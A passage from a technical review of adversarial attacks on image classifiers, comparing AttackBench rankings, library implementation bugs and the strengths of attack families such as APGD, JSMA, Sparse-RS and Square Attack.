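| L1 | PDPGD 93.2%, APGD 90.9%, FMN 90.4% | APGD 98.0%, PDPGD 97.3%, targeted APGD 94.8% |
| L2 | DDN 92.9%, APGD 92.9%, targeted APGD 92.2% | DDN 98.6%, targeted APGD 98.1%, basic iterative method 97.3% |
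| L-infinity | Targeted APGD 97.6%, APGD 97.5%, basic iterative method 94.6% | Targeted APGD 99.2%, PDPGD 98.2%, FMN 98.2% |

Targeted APGD tries several wrong classes as targets in turn and keeps the best result. FMN and DDN are minimum-norm attacks that enlarge or shrink their distance limit as they run. PDPGD adjusts the balance between the loss and the distance during the attack, whereas the Carlini–Wagner attack searches for that balance in separate runs.

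The choice of attack matters most for L0, where sigma-zero is more than ten points ahead of the next attack. For L-infinity, the basic iterative method from 2016 comes within about three points of the leader on both datasets. Nearly all the leading attacks rescale the gradient so that its size doesn't determine the step size. Every first-place attack also changes its step size as it runs.

Members of the AttackBench team also developed the attacks sigma-zero, FMN and DDN, and AdvLib, one of the libraries that did best. The code is public, so other researchers can check the results, but a replication by another team would be stronger evidence.

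### FGSM's score and JSMA's absence

Cinà and colleagues write that they excluded FGSM because it isn't iterative, yet their results include it. On CIFAR-10, FGSM scored 62.9% for L-infinity, and versions for L2 and L1 scored 37.9% and 28%. It used about 60 of the 2,000 calls it was allowed. For L-infinity, it still scored higher than the weakest implementations of DeepFool (46.8%) and the Carlini–Wagner attack (62.5%).

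JSMA is on the benchmark's list of attacks but has no score. This is probably because AttackBench runs only untargeted attacks, and Cinà and colleagues found that the version of JSMA in ART, a widely used library, has no untargeted mode. Wiyatno and colleagues had, however, tested two untargeted versions by 2019. The most similar attack with a score may be VFGA, which Combey co-developed and which also works with class probabilities. It needed the fewest calls of the leading L0 attacks, but it fooled the ImageNet networks on only 63.6% of images.

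The limit on calls would also have restricted the original JSMA. It needs the derivatives of every class, so one step on CIFAR-10 takes one forward pass and ten backward passes, which allows about 180 steps. On ImageNet, with 1,000 classes, a single step would take just over half the allowed calls, so the attack could change only one pair of inputs. A version that uses only the derivatives of the correct class's probability would need two calls per step on either dataset.

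An earlier comparison did include JSMA. *The Space of Adversarial Strategies* (Sheatsley, Pauley and colleagues, 2022) split well-known attacks into components, such as the loss, the saliency map and the random start, and recombined them into 576 attacks, 192 of them for L0. The team included McDaniel, one of JSMA's inventors. Their version of JSMA was untargeted and scored input features one at a time instead of in pairs.

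On MNIST, the attacks were ranked by the distance needed to reduce accuracy below 1%. Only about a third of the L0 attacks reduced it that far. JSMA ranked 30th in the results table but 32nd in the text, with a normalised distance of 0.17 compared with 0.10 for the best attack. Its saliency map was the weak component, since attacks that ranked inputs by DeepFool's rule, or simply by the gradient, almost always did better. Carlini and Wagner had shown that JSMA changed too many pixels but had not tested its parts separately. This result indicates that the saliency score is at least partly responsible, although it comes from a modified JSMA.

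### The same attack in different libraries

Implementations differed most for APGD, the self-adjusting version of PGD in AutoAttack. For L1 on CIFAR-10, the original code scored 90.9% and the ART version only 26%. In a follow-up, *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) report the same drop between AdvLib and ART. They warn that a model certified with a weak attack may still be easy to fool, which matters more now that the European AI Act sets robustness requirements for high-risk systems.

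Cinà and colleagues traced the drop to ART's default of starting APGD from five random points, while the original code starts from one. The extra starts use up calls at each distance limit, so the search ends before it has tried smaller limits. The drop is therefore partly due to the benchmark's budget, and ART's version still fooled the networks on 98.8% of images when distance was ignored. The restarts may not fully explain the drop, because it was much smaller for L-infinity, where ART's APGD scored 77.5% and the original 97.5%.

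Using the original code isn't always safer. For L-infinity on ImageNet, the original APGD scored 39.1%, while AdvLib's version scored 97%. The original used the cross-entropy loss by default, and AdvLib used the rescaled margin loss. Some implementations of the Carlini–Wagner attack and FAB also waste calls by computing the gradients of two logits separately, when a single backward pass could give the gradient of their difference.

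Cinà and colleagues also list five programming errors:

- The original code for the Brendel–Bethge attack crashes unless every starting image is misclassified.
- DeepFool in the TorchAttacks library can crash when it processes images in batches.
- FAB in TorchAttacks crashes when the user chooses the L1 distance.
- The L0 version of FMN in the Foolbox library crashes during its projection step.
- JSMA in ART has no untargeted version, which is a missing feature more than an error.

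The differences in APGD are more dangerous than a crash, because the attack finishes normally and the model looks more robust than it is. Someone who tests a defence with a library's default settings would have no obvious reason to doubt the result.

### The limits of the rankings

The optimality score compares an attack with the other attacks in the benchmark, not with the true nearest adversarial example. For L0, AttackBench tested only six implementations of five attacks, so sigma-zero's 98.4% mostly means it beat the other four. Sparse-RS wasn't among them because it doesn't use gradients, and GRS came later. Both were stronger than sigma-zero on every CIFAR-10 setting in the GRS tests, although those tests counted pixels, which put sigma-zero at a disadvantage. For the other distances, Cinà and colleagues left out implementations on ImageNet that had done poorly on CIFAR-10, so the ImageNet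 scores are based on 9 or 10 implementations per distance instead of 21 to 42. This may be one reason many of the ImageNet scores are higher.

Adding attacks also keeps improving the best known result. *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* (2024) combined 17 attacks and reduced the robust accuracy of leading CIFAR-10 defences to as much as 0.99 percentage points below AutoAttack's figure. AutoAttack, the standard test, therefore seems close to what known L-infinity attacks can achieve together.

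The choice of networks can change the ranking. ALMA, a minimum-norm attack, scored 97% for L1 on the undefended CIFAR-10 network and 96% on one of the adversarially trained ones, but only 17% on the k-Winners-Take-All network. The original and AdvLib versions of FAB scored at least 83% on the first two networks and 10% or less on the third. Because the average covers only five networks, one unusual defence can drop a generally strong attack from the top ranks. High scores on the k-Winners-Take-All network are also hard to interpret. Sigma-zero reached 96.7% there, but every attack relied on gradients that the defence had made misleading, so all of them may have missed adversarial examples much closer to the original inputs.

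A limit of 2,000 calls puts attacks that converge slowly at a disadvantage. The Carlini–Wagner attack normally takes up to 10,000 steps for each value of its constant c, so Cinà and colleagues had to shorten it. Its low score for L-infinity doesn't show how well it would do with more time. Counting calls also ignores other computation, such as JSMA's search through pairs of pixels. Sheatsley and colleagues instead added running time, weighted by how much the attacker cares about speed, to the distance. Even without counting time, none of their 576 attacks was the best at every distance.

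Their MNIST ranking also depends heavily on the definition of success. DeepFool and FAB reduced accuracy sharply with tiny changes but never got it below 1%, so the ranking treated them as failures. A score based on the whole accuracy curve, like AttackBench's, avoids this problem. But testing a model at a perturbation limit of 8/255 requires the attack that is strongest at that limit, which may not have the highest average score.

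### The families side by side

The next table compares the main attack families. Its last column combines the benchmark results with the evidence on black-box, sparse and physical attacks, which AttackBench doesn't cover.

| Family | Distance | Access needed | How it chooses a step | Can it undo a step? | Cost per step | Best present use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | L-infinity | Gradients | Sign of every derivative | No, it takes only one | One gradient | Quick checks and fast adversarial training |
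| PGD and APGD | L-infinity, L2, L1 | Gradients | Gradient step, then projection | Yes | One gradient | Standard tests and adversarial training |
| DeepFool | L2, L-infinity | Gradients | Shortest path to a flat boundary | Yes | One gradient per class | Quick estimates of the nearest error |
| Carlini–Wagner | L2, L-infinity, L0 | Gradients | Gradient of distance plus margin loss | Yes, but the L0 version can't bring back an excluded pixel | One gradient, over thousands of steps | High-confidence examples and slow cross-checks |
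| JSMA | L0 | Gradients | Pair with the highest saliency score | No | Derivatives of all classes and a search over pairs | Small inputs and yes-or-no features |
| Sigma-zero and Sparse-PGD | L0 | Gradients | Gradient step, then removal of weak changes | Yes | One gradient | Fast sparse tests |
| GRS | L0 | Gradients | Random swap that favours promising pixels | Yes | A gradient and a check of the margin | Strongest single sparse test on most networks |
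| Sparse-RS | L0 | Scores | Random swap | Yes | One query | Sparse tests without gradients |
| Square Attack | L-infinity, L2 | Scores | Random square | Yes | One query | Black-box tests and detecting gradient masking |
| ZOO and NES | L2, L-infinity | Scores | Estimated gradient | Yes | Many queries | Targeted attacks on services that return scores |
| Boundary Attack and HopSkipJump | L2, L-infinity | Labels | Move along the boundary towards the original | Yes | From a few queries to hundreds | Services that return only labels |
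| Transfer attacks | Usually L-infinity | A substitute model | Gradient of the substitute | Yes | One gradient, no queries | Services that limit or monitor queries |
| EOT | Varies | Gradients | Average gradient over random changes | Yes | One gradient per random change | Physical objects and randomised defences |

All these attacks repeatedly assess how a small set of possible changes would affect the network's output. Gradient attacks predict the effect from derivatives, while random searches make the change and measure the result. Prediction takes little compute because one gradient covers every input feature at once, but it becomes unreliable when the change is large or the defence masks its gradients. Random searches measure the true effect, but they have to test each change separately.

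JSMA is a greedy L0 search. Like Sparse-RS, it tries to change few inputs, and like PGD, it uses gradients, but unlike either of them it can't correct a bad choice. This combination works poorly on photographs, because L0 attacks make large changes whose effects derivatives predict badly. The sparse attacks below it in the table can all revise their choices, and Sparse-RS and GRS also test each swap before keeping it.

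Some of JSMA's disadvantages disappear on binary data, such as the app features altered in malware attacks. A malware detector has only two classes, and their probabilities sum to 1, so a single gradient gives the entire Jacobian. The version of JSMA that Grosse and colleagues used adds one feature at a time, so it needs only one gradient per feature.
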